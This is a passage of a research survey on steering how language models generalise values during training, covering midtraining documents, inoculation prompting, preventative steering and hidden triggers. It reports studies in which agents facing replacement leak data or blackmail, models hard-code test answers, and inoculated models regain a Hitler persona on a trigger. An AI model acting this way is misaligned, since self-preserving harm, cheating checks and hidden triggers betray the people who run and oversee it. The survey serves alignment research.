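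Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these transfers before training. The simplest method used a program to turn the written descriptions of two values into lists of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were. Another method compared the values' persona vectors. A value's persona vector is the average difference between the untrained model's activations on replies it produced supporting the value and on replies it produced opposing it. If two vectors point in similar directions, training on one value should promote the other.

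The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured transfers, while the descriptions reached 0.05. Methods that compare by similarity could have reached at most 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on A may help B more than training on B helps A.

The wording of two values is almost no help in predicting whether training a model to have one will also give it the other. This is a problem for people drafting a model spec, because they choose values by reading and discussing descriptions of them. Liu and colleagues mention a study in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic and less accurate. A description of warmth doesn't include agreeing with a user's mistakes, but the two may well occur together in the conversations from which a model learned what warmth is.

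A person or a stronger program might extract more information from the descriptions than this program did. But the same program did substantially better when Liu and colleagues gave it example replies instead, which suggests that the descriptions lack information about behaviour. The activations are also far from enough, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. Developers would still have to train a model and test it. Another weakness is that one language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, labelled or wrote the training data, generated the scenarios and scored the answers, so its interpretation of each value affected both the training and the test.

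Different models appear to organise values in similar ways. Liu and colleagues compared which values had similar persona vectors in each model, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between models. The measured transfers also agreed, with an average correlation of 0.76, though the correlations were much higher between models trained by the same method (0.87 to 0.94) than between models trained by different methods (0.58 to 0.69). Similar pretraining text may explain the agreement, but models trained by the same method also received the same or very similar fine-tuning data. The lower correlations between methods suggest that the prior does not fully determine what transfers, and that changing the fine-tuning method can affect it.

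Liu and colleagues also tested whether values that lie close together are easier to maintain. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation, as if the model had already given it, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Sets with more similar persona vectors were easier to maintain, with a correlation of 0.43, while similarity between the written descriptions made no significant difference. This may be because six values are easier to follow together when they call for much the same behaviour.

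## Training on documents to set the bias in advance

A model's earlier training affects which value it infers from ambiguous examples, so developers have begun to add a stage before fine-tuning, which is a form of midtraining. They have other models write thousands of documents that describe how the model should behave and why. The model learns to predict these documents just as it learned to predict its pretraining text, and the developers then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the behaviour. The documents are meant to work by changing the model's prior.

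In the bird-name experiment, the prior odds between the personas presumably came from text that nobody had selected to set them. Training on documents that link the demonstrated behaviour to one value should raise the odds of that value in advance.

### A taste for cream cheese

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026), using chat transcripts that express tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these tastes might value affordability, value American things, or just like certain cheeses. The researchers wrote one model spec that explained the tastes by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

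The affordability copy preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the American copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese transcripts showed these values less strongly.

Documents could produce this result in two ways. They might change how the model interprets the cheese transcripts, or they might simply make it more pro-American whatever it sees next. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two effects. If *T* is how strongly a model expresses the value, they calculated

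[*T*(documents, cheese) − *T*(no documents, cheese)] − [*T*(documents, no cheese) − *T*(no documents, no cheese)]

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on models that saw the cheese transcripts, and the second is their effect on models that did not. If the documents only teach the value directly, the brackets are equal and the result is zero. A positive result means the documents have more influence when the model also has demonstrations to interpret.

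Of the twelve results (six models tested on two values), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for American values (0.16) and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues did not have all the original data and scoring code, and they trained each model only once per condition, so some of the failures may come from differences in procedure. Even so, a developer could not rely on an effect that appears in about half of the cases.

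### Agents that learn they may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, *agentic misalignment*. In these tests, a language model manages a company's email. It learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. Their spec for this experiment explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

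The demonstrations that followed were single replies in ordinary conversations. They involved no email, tools or threat of replacement, so the tests were well out of distribution. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained models on the demonstrations alone, with written reasoning before each reply. This baseline follows the first stage of an existing method called deliberative alignment. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action.

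| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Neither stage alone came close to the combined result. The documents also reduced the need for written reasoning in the demonstrations. Models trained on the documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning did better than models trained only on demonstrations with reasoning. This could help developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble and would prefer not to train on it directly.

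This result has held up better than the cheese experiment. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and measured rates of 3.3% and 10.7%, close to the original figures. They also repeated the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 and got 6% with the documents and 44% without them.

The advantage may shrink as developers add demonstrations. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every size. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many demonstrations to match them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many when the demonstrations had no written reasoning, but only ten times as many when they did. At the largest sizes, Qwen3 without the documents caught up if its demonstrations included reasoning. Both versions then almost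 stopped taking harmful actions, so the test doesn't show whether the documents would still help on harder cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not add much to large-scale reasoning training.

### Reasons or more rules

Developers who write such documents can rely more on explicit rules, as OpenAI's model spec does, or more on explanations meant to develop judgement, as Anthropic's constitution does. Explaining why a rule exists might help a model handle cases the rule doesn't cover, but a longer list of rules covers more cases and leaves less room for interpretation.

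Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, a second added the reasons for each rule, and a third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and all three models trained on the same amount of text. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful actions in the email tests.

The reasons had a clearer advantage against one kind of failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. The table shows how often this happened.

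| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is some evidence that giving reasons helps, although the difference is small in Qwen3 and the comparison covers only five rules and one family of tests. Anthropic also has a stake in the result, since it had already chosen to explain its values at length.

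*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from Anthropic's work on Claude. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines to do something unethical that would advance its goal. The scenarios closely resembled the tests, but harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios with an added instruction, such as to care about honesty and established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more, and training on the best set reduced harmful actions to about 3%.

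Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better still, even though they looked much less like the tests. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced harmful actions to about 1%, a result that took about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

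Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is plausible, but their data sets differed in more than the amount of reasoning. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting probably improved the advice itself as well as its explanations. Li and colleagues' comparison controls for this better because all three specs contain the same rules.

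### Stories about AI in general

Other researchers have used documents about AI systems in general. Pretraining text contains many stories of AI systems that deceive or overthrow people, and a model might learn from them how an AI can be expected to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the content about AI.

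Their test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. They based 2,671 of the questions on articles about AI safety. For each of these, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the aligned action, and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one. In each document, the AI explains why it avoided the other action. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

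| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The model's improvement on the textbook questions shows that it did more than memorise answers. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Both models then received the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

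The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later trained the models on harmful data. The models were also too weak to handle a company's email over many steps, which is much harder than choosing between two written options.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini reasoning model. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about misaligned AI. A third copy had no extra documents. All three then had the same reasoning training, with supervised examples and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

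On the two-option questions, the copies came out in the expected order, with aligned documents best and misaligned documents worst. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller again on the textbook questions. They mostly disappeared on more realistic tests:

- **Conversations.** These tests included real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that tended to draw deceptive replies. The copies with aligned and misaligned documents had similar scores on all but two tests. Aligned documents gave better results in a blackmail scenario, and misaligned documents gave better results on a benchmark of concern for human wellbeing.
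- **Agent tasks.** These included chances to break rules secretly and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

In the conversations, both copies trained on extra documents did at least as well as the copy without them. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behave. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that, after fine-tuning, a model trained on documents about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than one trained on ordinary text.

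### What survives reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail in one scenario from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. OpenAI's result raises the question of whether later training erases the effect of such documents. In a separate experiment on a small Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. However, that training used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described.

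Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work and never mentions cost, while a rival rule is to choose the cheapest crew. They trained a version of Google's Gemma 4 on documents about the charter, then on cases where both rules pick the same crew, so that this second stage favoured neither rule. When the model learned these cases from demonstrations, the documents raised its rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points when the two rules conflicted. When it learned the same cases by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points.

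A version that reasoned in writing also lost a little of its benefit during reinforcement learning. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. The model still had the information, but this training had not taught it to decide by the charter.

### Contrary and missing demonstrations

Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 demonstrations that fitted both rules. When the rules conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, while a copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This is a stronger version of the cheese result in a larger model. Real fine-tuning data contain mistakes, however, so a useful prior also has to withstand some contrary examples.

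They then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases where the rules conflict and the right answer follows the rule the documents opposed. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

This is less surprising than the 2% figure makes it sound. The other 98% of the demonstrations fitted both rules equally well, so all the evidence in the fine-tuning data that could separate the rules favoured profit. If each contrary example multiplied the odds in favour of profit by nine, as in the noisy clerks example, 164 of them would multiply the odds by more than 10¹⁵⁰, which would outweigh any reasonable prior.

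A second experiment is more worrying because most of its demonstrations showed the right behaviour. Baines and colleagues returned to the email tests and replaced some of the good demonstrations with replies that violated the spec. With 2% bad replies, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. The documents still helped a great deal, since the rate without them was 65%. With 20% bad replies, the rate with the documents was about 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant, returning to its original rate only when 80% of the replies were bad.

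A developer might not notice such a change by talking to the model. The charter model with 164 contrary demonstrations was about as likely as the one without them to discuss the charter and to say it preferred following rules to making a profit.

Developers also want the documents to cover behaviour that fine-tuning does not demonstrate. Seven clauses of the charter can decide a case, but Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five in fine-tuning. On the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Some of the documents contained worked examples of these two clauses, and the gains shrank in both models when the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions.

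Another experiment used documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, and then fine-tuning that demonstrated four of them. The largest model, trained on the most documents, used the other four rules correctly about 75% of the time before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards. Fine-tuning on some of the rules had made the model less likely to follow the rest, which is close to the opposite of the method's purpose, although a rule about capital letters in code may not generalise in the same way as a moral principle.

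### Why the studies disagree

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) is an informal report on training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's good traits and then on conversations showing those traits. The table compares the six studies.

| Study | Documents | Training after the documents | Model | Tests | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
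| Li and colleagues | The model's own spec, with reasons | Demonstrations of the spec | Qwen models, 32 billion parameters | Agent facing replacement | Large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories of good AIs | General chat, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Small and medium Claude models | Blackmail and similar scenarios | Large and lasting |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs making good choices in risky situations | General chat and preferences, some on safety | 6.9 billion parameters | Two-option questions | Large |
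| OpenAI | Some of the same documents as Tice and colleagues | Reasoning training without safety examples | Similar to o4-mini | Two-option questions, realistic chats and agent tasks | Clear on the questions, inconsistent elsewhere |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing chosen traits | Demonstrations of the traits | Gemini 3 Flash | Long conversations and agent tasks | Positive on most tests |
| Baines and colleagues | An invented charter | Demonstrations or reinforcement learning | 12 to 110 billion parameters | Cases where the rules conflict | Large after ambiguous demonstrations, otherwise weak |

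Four of these six sets of results come from developers studying their own models or methods. The two most favourable came from Anthropic, which uses such documents in training Claude. OpenAI's negative result concerned documents written by outside researchers. The Tice and Baines groups mostly work outside the large AI companies, but the field is small, and each group includes a researcher with ties to the method's other studies.

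These results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI found the same pattern as Tice and colleagues on the two-option questions. Its disappointing results came from kinds of test that Tice and colleagues did not run.

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the rest. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Li and colleagues got their large effect with 41 million. The content of the documents also differed. OpenAI's described AIs in general, whereas Li and colleagues' explained the principles of a particular spec. This could matter because a model might learn how fictional AIs behave without applying it to itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. However, they also reduced harmful actions with 14 million tokens of stories about fictional AIs, so documents about other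 AIs can work.

The training that followed the documents seems the most likely explanation for the different results. Li and colleagues followed their documents with demonstrations of the same values, and the documents alone had much less effect. OpenAI followed its documents with mathematics and coding, which contained no moral behaviour for the model to interpret using the documents. Baines and colleagues kept the documents the same but replaced demonstrations with reinforcement learning, which removed most of the effect in one model. The later training would explain why the effect lasted for Kutasov and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness.

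Timing may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Tice and colleagues added documents either throughout the training before fine-tuning or only in its final 1%, and the results were almost the same (13.2% and 15.2% misaligned choices). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that timing made a large difference. They inserted short first-person moral reflections, based on a constitution, into about 10% of the pretraining documents of a model with three billion parameters. When the reflections appeared from the start, the model gave more weight to truthfulness and justice and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Reflections added only at the end of pretraining had neither effect, though they protected the model at least as well against attempts to make it answer harmful requests. In the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew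 from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model with less training to 19 in the larger one.

Late documents can work, since both Anthropic studies used them, but they may be harder to get right. Google DeepMind's team spent many weeks without a positive result, and their early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used documents to limit what a model learned from harmful fine-tuning data. This worked on a model with 120 billion parameters, but not reliably on related models with 30 and 550 billion. OpenAI tried only one set of documents in one training pipeline, so its result could reflect a poor recipe. The most informative next experiment would be to train OpenAI's model on documents about its own spec, run the same reasoning training with and without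 demonstrations of that spec, and compare the results on the same realistic tests.

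## Changing what fine-tuning prefers

Training on documents changes a model before it sees the demonstrations. Developers can also change the conditions of fine-tuning without changing the starting model or the demonstrations. If the demonstrations show an unwanted trait, they add something to the training that accounts for the trait, then remove it afterwards. Ideally, the trait disappears too.

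### Requesting the trait during training

The simplest method is *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on such answers normally uses Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. But when the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model almost never replied in Spanish, though it still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

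The trait spreads less because the instruction reduces the training pressure towards it. Suppose the model would reply in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 99% of the time with it. Fine-tuning minimises −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the demonstrated behaviour. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's log-odds of replying in Spanish has size 1 − *p*. At the start of training, the pressure towards Spanish is therefore 0.99 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. The pressure towards capitals stays about the same, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

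With the instruction added, the training examples fit "always reply in Spanish" and "reply in Spanish when told to" equally well. The model already follows the second rule, so it can fit the examples that way with almost no change to its weights.

This explanation depends on what the instruction means to the model. To test this, Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to reply in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish replies written in capitals. "You are Bob" now worked about as well against Spanish as a direct instruction, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

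The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention flaws in the code did not have this effect.

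Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea independently in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, every training example was a program that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, a model trained only on these programs did better on new problems than it had before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

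Another of their experiments tested shortcut learning. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores and other reviews always had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. When they told the model during training that reviews about ambience score higher, it regained most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. An instruction about food instead of ambience helped much less. So inoculation can work even when no training example separates the shortcut from the intended rule, but the designers have to know what the shortcut is.

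The most practical evidence comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Most other tests have used supervised fine-tuning on artificial data. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates its own training examples, so an instruction to cheat can lead it to try more ways of cheating.

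The wording can also matter a great deal. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". They recommend choosing the instructions that most strongly produce the trait in the model before it is trained. Across four tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it later protected against the trait ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for a model that did not reliably follow instructions.

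### Hidden triggers

If every example of the trait comes with the same instruction, the data don't determine how the model should behave when the instruction is slightly different. The model might show the trait only when a user requests it, or whenever a prompt looks roughly like the training prompts.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models often do the latter. One of their data sets mixed 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used the answer format from those 90 examples. The researchers then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In seven of ten training runs, this reduced the rate to 1% or less when they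 tested the model without the instruction. When they put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies, although the results varied widely between runs.

Dubiński and colleagues also qualify an earlier finding that models trained to write insecure code for a computer security class seemed free of broad misalignment. When they put ordinary questions in a similar educational setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

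These experiments trained models on answers written by other systems, whereas a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own, so the results may not apply there. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by itself or by another model. Under the original instruction, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite instructions. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it is unclear whether MacDiarmid and colleagues' training left similar triggers behind.

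Other work has found the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues put an invented token into their inoculation prompts, and a cue like those in training raised their model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour in two sizes of Qwen2.5. Similarity between the model's internal states under the new prompt and under the training prompt predicted this better than similarity in wording. A developer therefore can't find all the triggers by searching for prompts worded like the training prompt.

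These triggers are a serious weakness, but the obvious alternative, diluting bad data with good, can leave triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when they told it to format its answers like code. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a way to narrow the triggers. Only examples with the unwanted trait get the inoculation prompt, while clean examples get other prompts, including ones that negate it. The clean examples are then training evidence that similar prompts do not call for the trait. This requires developers to be able to tell which examples are clean.

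### Working on the activations

*Preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, supplies the trait through the model's activations instead of its instructions. The developers first compute a persona vector *v* for the trait, much as Liu and colleagues did for values, from replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite. During fine-tuning, the program changes the activations *h* at one layer to

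*h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. After training, the program stops adding *v*.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), does the opposite. It removes the unwanted concept during training, so that the model has to fit the data without it. Riché and colleagues describe the procedure. The developers first fine-tune a copy of the model normally and find the main directions in which its activations changed. A person or another model reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and picks out the directions that represent something unwanted. The developers then start again from the original model and change its activations during fine-tuning to

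*h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

The columns of *Q* are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Suppose that *h* is (2, 1) and the only unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8). Then *Q*ᵀ*h* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the program subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the unwanted direction. The subtraction also affects the gradients, so training cannot use that direction. At deployment, the program no longer changes the activations.

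In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, mainly on a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They trained the model on replies that recommend cruelty and manipulation, then had another model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. They set the two methods to comparable strengths by measuring how much each stopped the model from learning a harmless habit, writing in capitals, from the same data.

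| | No protection | Inoculation prompting | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Replies in capitals, in the calibration test | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Average loss on the evil data before training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |

Both methods reduced the evil score by about two thirds, but the model also learned only about half as much of the harmless habit of using capitals. Stronger settings removed nearly all of the evil but also blocked the capitals. A developer who fine-tunes a model to teach it something useful may find this loss of learning unacceptable.

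The last row shows that inoculation makes the evil replies less surprising, as Tan and colleagues proposed, while steering at this strength makes them more surprising. Steering makes the model show more of the trait than the training data do, so training pushes the model away from the trait. This may be why steering also works on a model that is already evil. When Grant and colleagues trained such a model further on the same data, steering lowered its final score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation lowered it by only 0.7 points. They drew each inoculation prompt from a set of three. A single fixed prompt worked better, but still removed much less of an existing trait than steering did.

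They then changed the training signal directly. When they forced its component along the evil vector to point away from evil, the score after one round of training was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing it towards evil produced a score of 97.7 even on harmless data, though the model also became much less coherent. Deleting the component left the score at 89.6, so the model could evidently learn the trait through other directions. Other methods that block only a few directions could fail in the same way. Nadaf's experiment instead blocked too much, because removing the directions shared by reckless personas also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

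Neither method works in every case. On Llama 3.1-8B, inoculation reduced the evil score to 0.9, while steering reduced it only to 55.8. Steering also reduced Qwen2.5's tendency to make things up only slightly, from 99.3 to 86.0.

Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine settings with different models and traits. Of the existing methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best average trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. Concept ablation did less well, but they had changed how it finds its directions, so the comparison did not test the original method exactly.

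They also proposed a method called *inoculation adapters*. An adapter is a small set of extra weights. The developers train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait, freeze it, attach it while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, and then discard it. This works for traits that no instruction can produce. In one setting, the training replies were French text in a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not write on request. Models trained with inoculation adapters learned French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting failed to keep the cipher from being learned. In three settings, the researchers found no new hidden triggers after using the basic version, perhaps because the trait depends on an adapter that no longer exists. However, it preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, and the uncertainty over all nine settings was large.

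### Naming the problem in advance

All of these methods require some knowledge of the unwanted trait.

| Method | What the developers must provide |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the trait that already makes the model show it |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the trait on its own |
| Preventative steering | Replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite |
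| Concept ablation | A judgement about which directions represent something unwanted |

Wichers and colleagues list this as a limitation of inoculation prompting. A broader instruction can help. Tan and colleagues used a single sentence about a malicious assistant that worked on three data sets, and another of their instructions, which mentioned only "an unusual token", defended against a hidden trigger. But the designers of the file-release system could not have inoculated it against approving every written request, because they had not noticed that the owners' requests were all in writing.

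Concept ablation demands less foresight, because somebody only has to recognise the problem among the directions that fine-tuning changed. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, move this inspection to before training. Their program takes preference data, uses a model's internal features to find concepts that separate the preferred replies from the rejected ones, and shows these concepts to a person. If the person rejects a concept, the developers can inoculate or steer against it, filter the data, or change the reward from *r* to

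*r* − λ*s*

where *s* measures how strongly a reply shows the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. When Bhalla and colleagues inspected Dolci, a widely used public preference data set, they found that training on it made a model easier to trick into breaking its safety rules.

They also planted five traits, including overconfidence and avoidance of conflict, in 5% of the training data. Inoculation, steering and the corrected reward generally reduced these traits a good deal, while filtering was less reliable for diffuse ones. Inspection is probably the most useful addition to these methods, because it can reveal a pattern nobody was looking for. For the file system, it might have shown that ownership and writing each separated the approvals from the refusals. Somebody would still have had to decide which one should count. Inspection would also miss any pattern that the model's features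 do not represent.

### A preference that lasts

These interventions protect only the training run in which they are used. If developers later fine-tune the same model on new data without the instruction or the vector, the method does not steer it towards the intended generalisation. A lasting tendency to learn aligned solutions when the data also fit misaligned ones would be more useful. Researchers could test for this tendency by fine-tuning the model on several new ambiguous datasets and measuring which values it learns from each.

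Learning theory has a model of how a learner could acquire such a tendency. In *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, Baxter (2020) assumes that the learner faces an environment of related problems, such as recognising different handwritten characters, and searches for a bias that suits all of them. The learner needs more than one problem because the ideal bias for a single problem would be its solution. Baxter gives one version of the model in terms of hypothesis classes and another in terms of priors.

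File offices can illustrate the version with priors. Suppose that in every office the true rule is either O, release if the owner asks, or W, release if the request is in writing. The learner starts by treating every proportion of O offices as equally likely. It then sees 20 offices whose records clearly show that the rule is O. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next office uses O is 21/22, or about 95%. If that office's records fit both rules, the learner will now strongly favour O.

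The learner has acquired a useful prior only because the records of the earlier offices separated the two rules. It also has to assume that the new office resembles the old ones. Ebtekar and colleagues' counting argument shows that solved problems alone cannot justify this assumption. Baxter's models cover only supervised learning, so we can infer little from them about agents that learn from reward.

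Designers can generate problems from a prior they have chosen instead of using naturally occurring ones. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, sampled many artificial languages from a Bayesian prior and adjusted a network's starting weights until it could learn a new language from a few examples. The starting weights then encode the prior, much as the two-feature learner's preference depended on where its training began.

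Their prior concerned the structure of languages. Document training has a similar purpose for values, but it describes the values in prose, and researchers have to test the network to find out what prior results. It is an open question whether the more explicit method would work for values. Somebody would have to write a program that generates moral problems with the right answers, and any mistaken idea of fairness in that program would become part of the network's starting point.

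## Does a preference for simplicity favour intended goals?

Most developers rely on the inductive biases of ordinary training, which lean towards simple rules, rather than writing out a prior over moral problems. Optimists expect these biases to favour the goals that designers intend, while pessimists expect them to favour other goals that lead to equally good behaviour in training. The dispute is hard to settle by testing, because the rival goals lead to different behaviour only in situations that training leaves out.

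### Reporting the truth or predicting a belief

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the clearest formal case of the dispute. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they put a false picture in front of the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out what the thief will do. The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

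The designers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what a person who watched the video would believe. The two reporters disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the designers most need the truth. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

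Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside and asked whether a penalty added to the loss could favour the direct translator when both reporters fit perfectly. They treated the problem as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a possible world where it fails.

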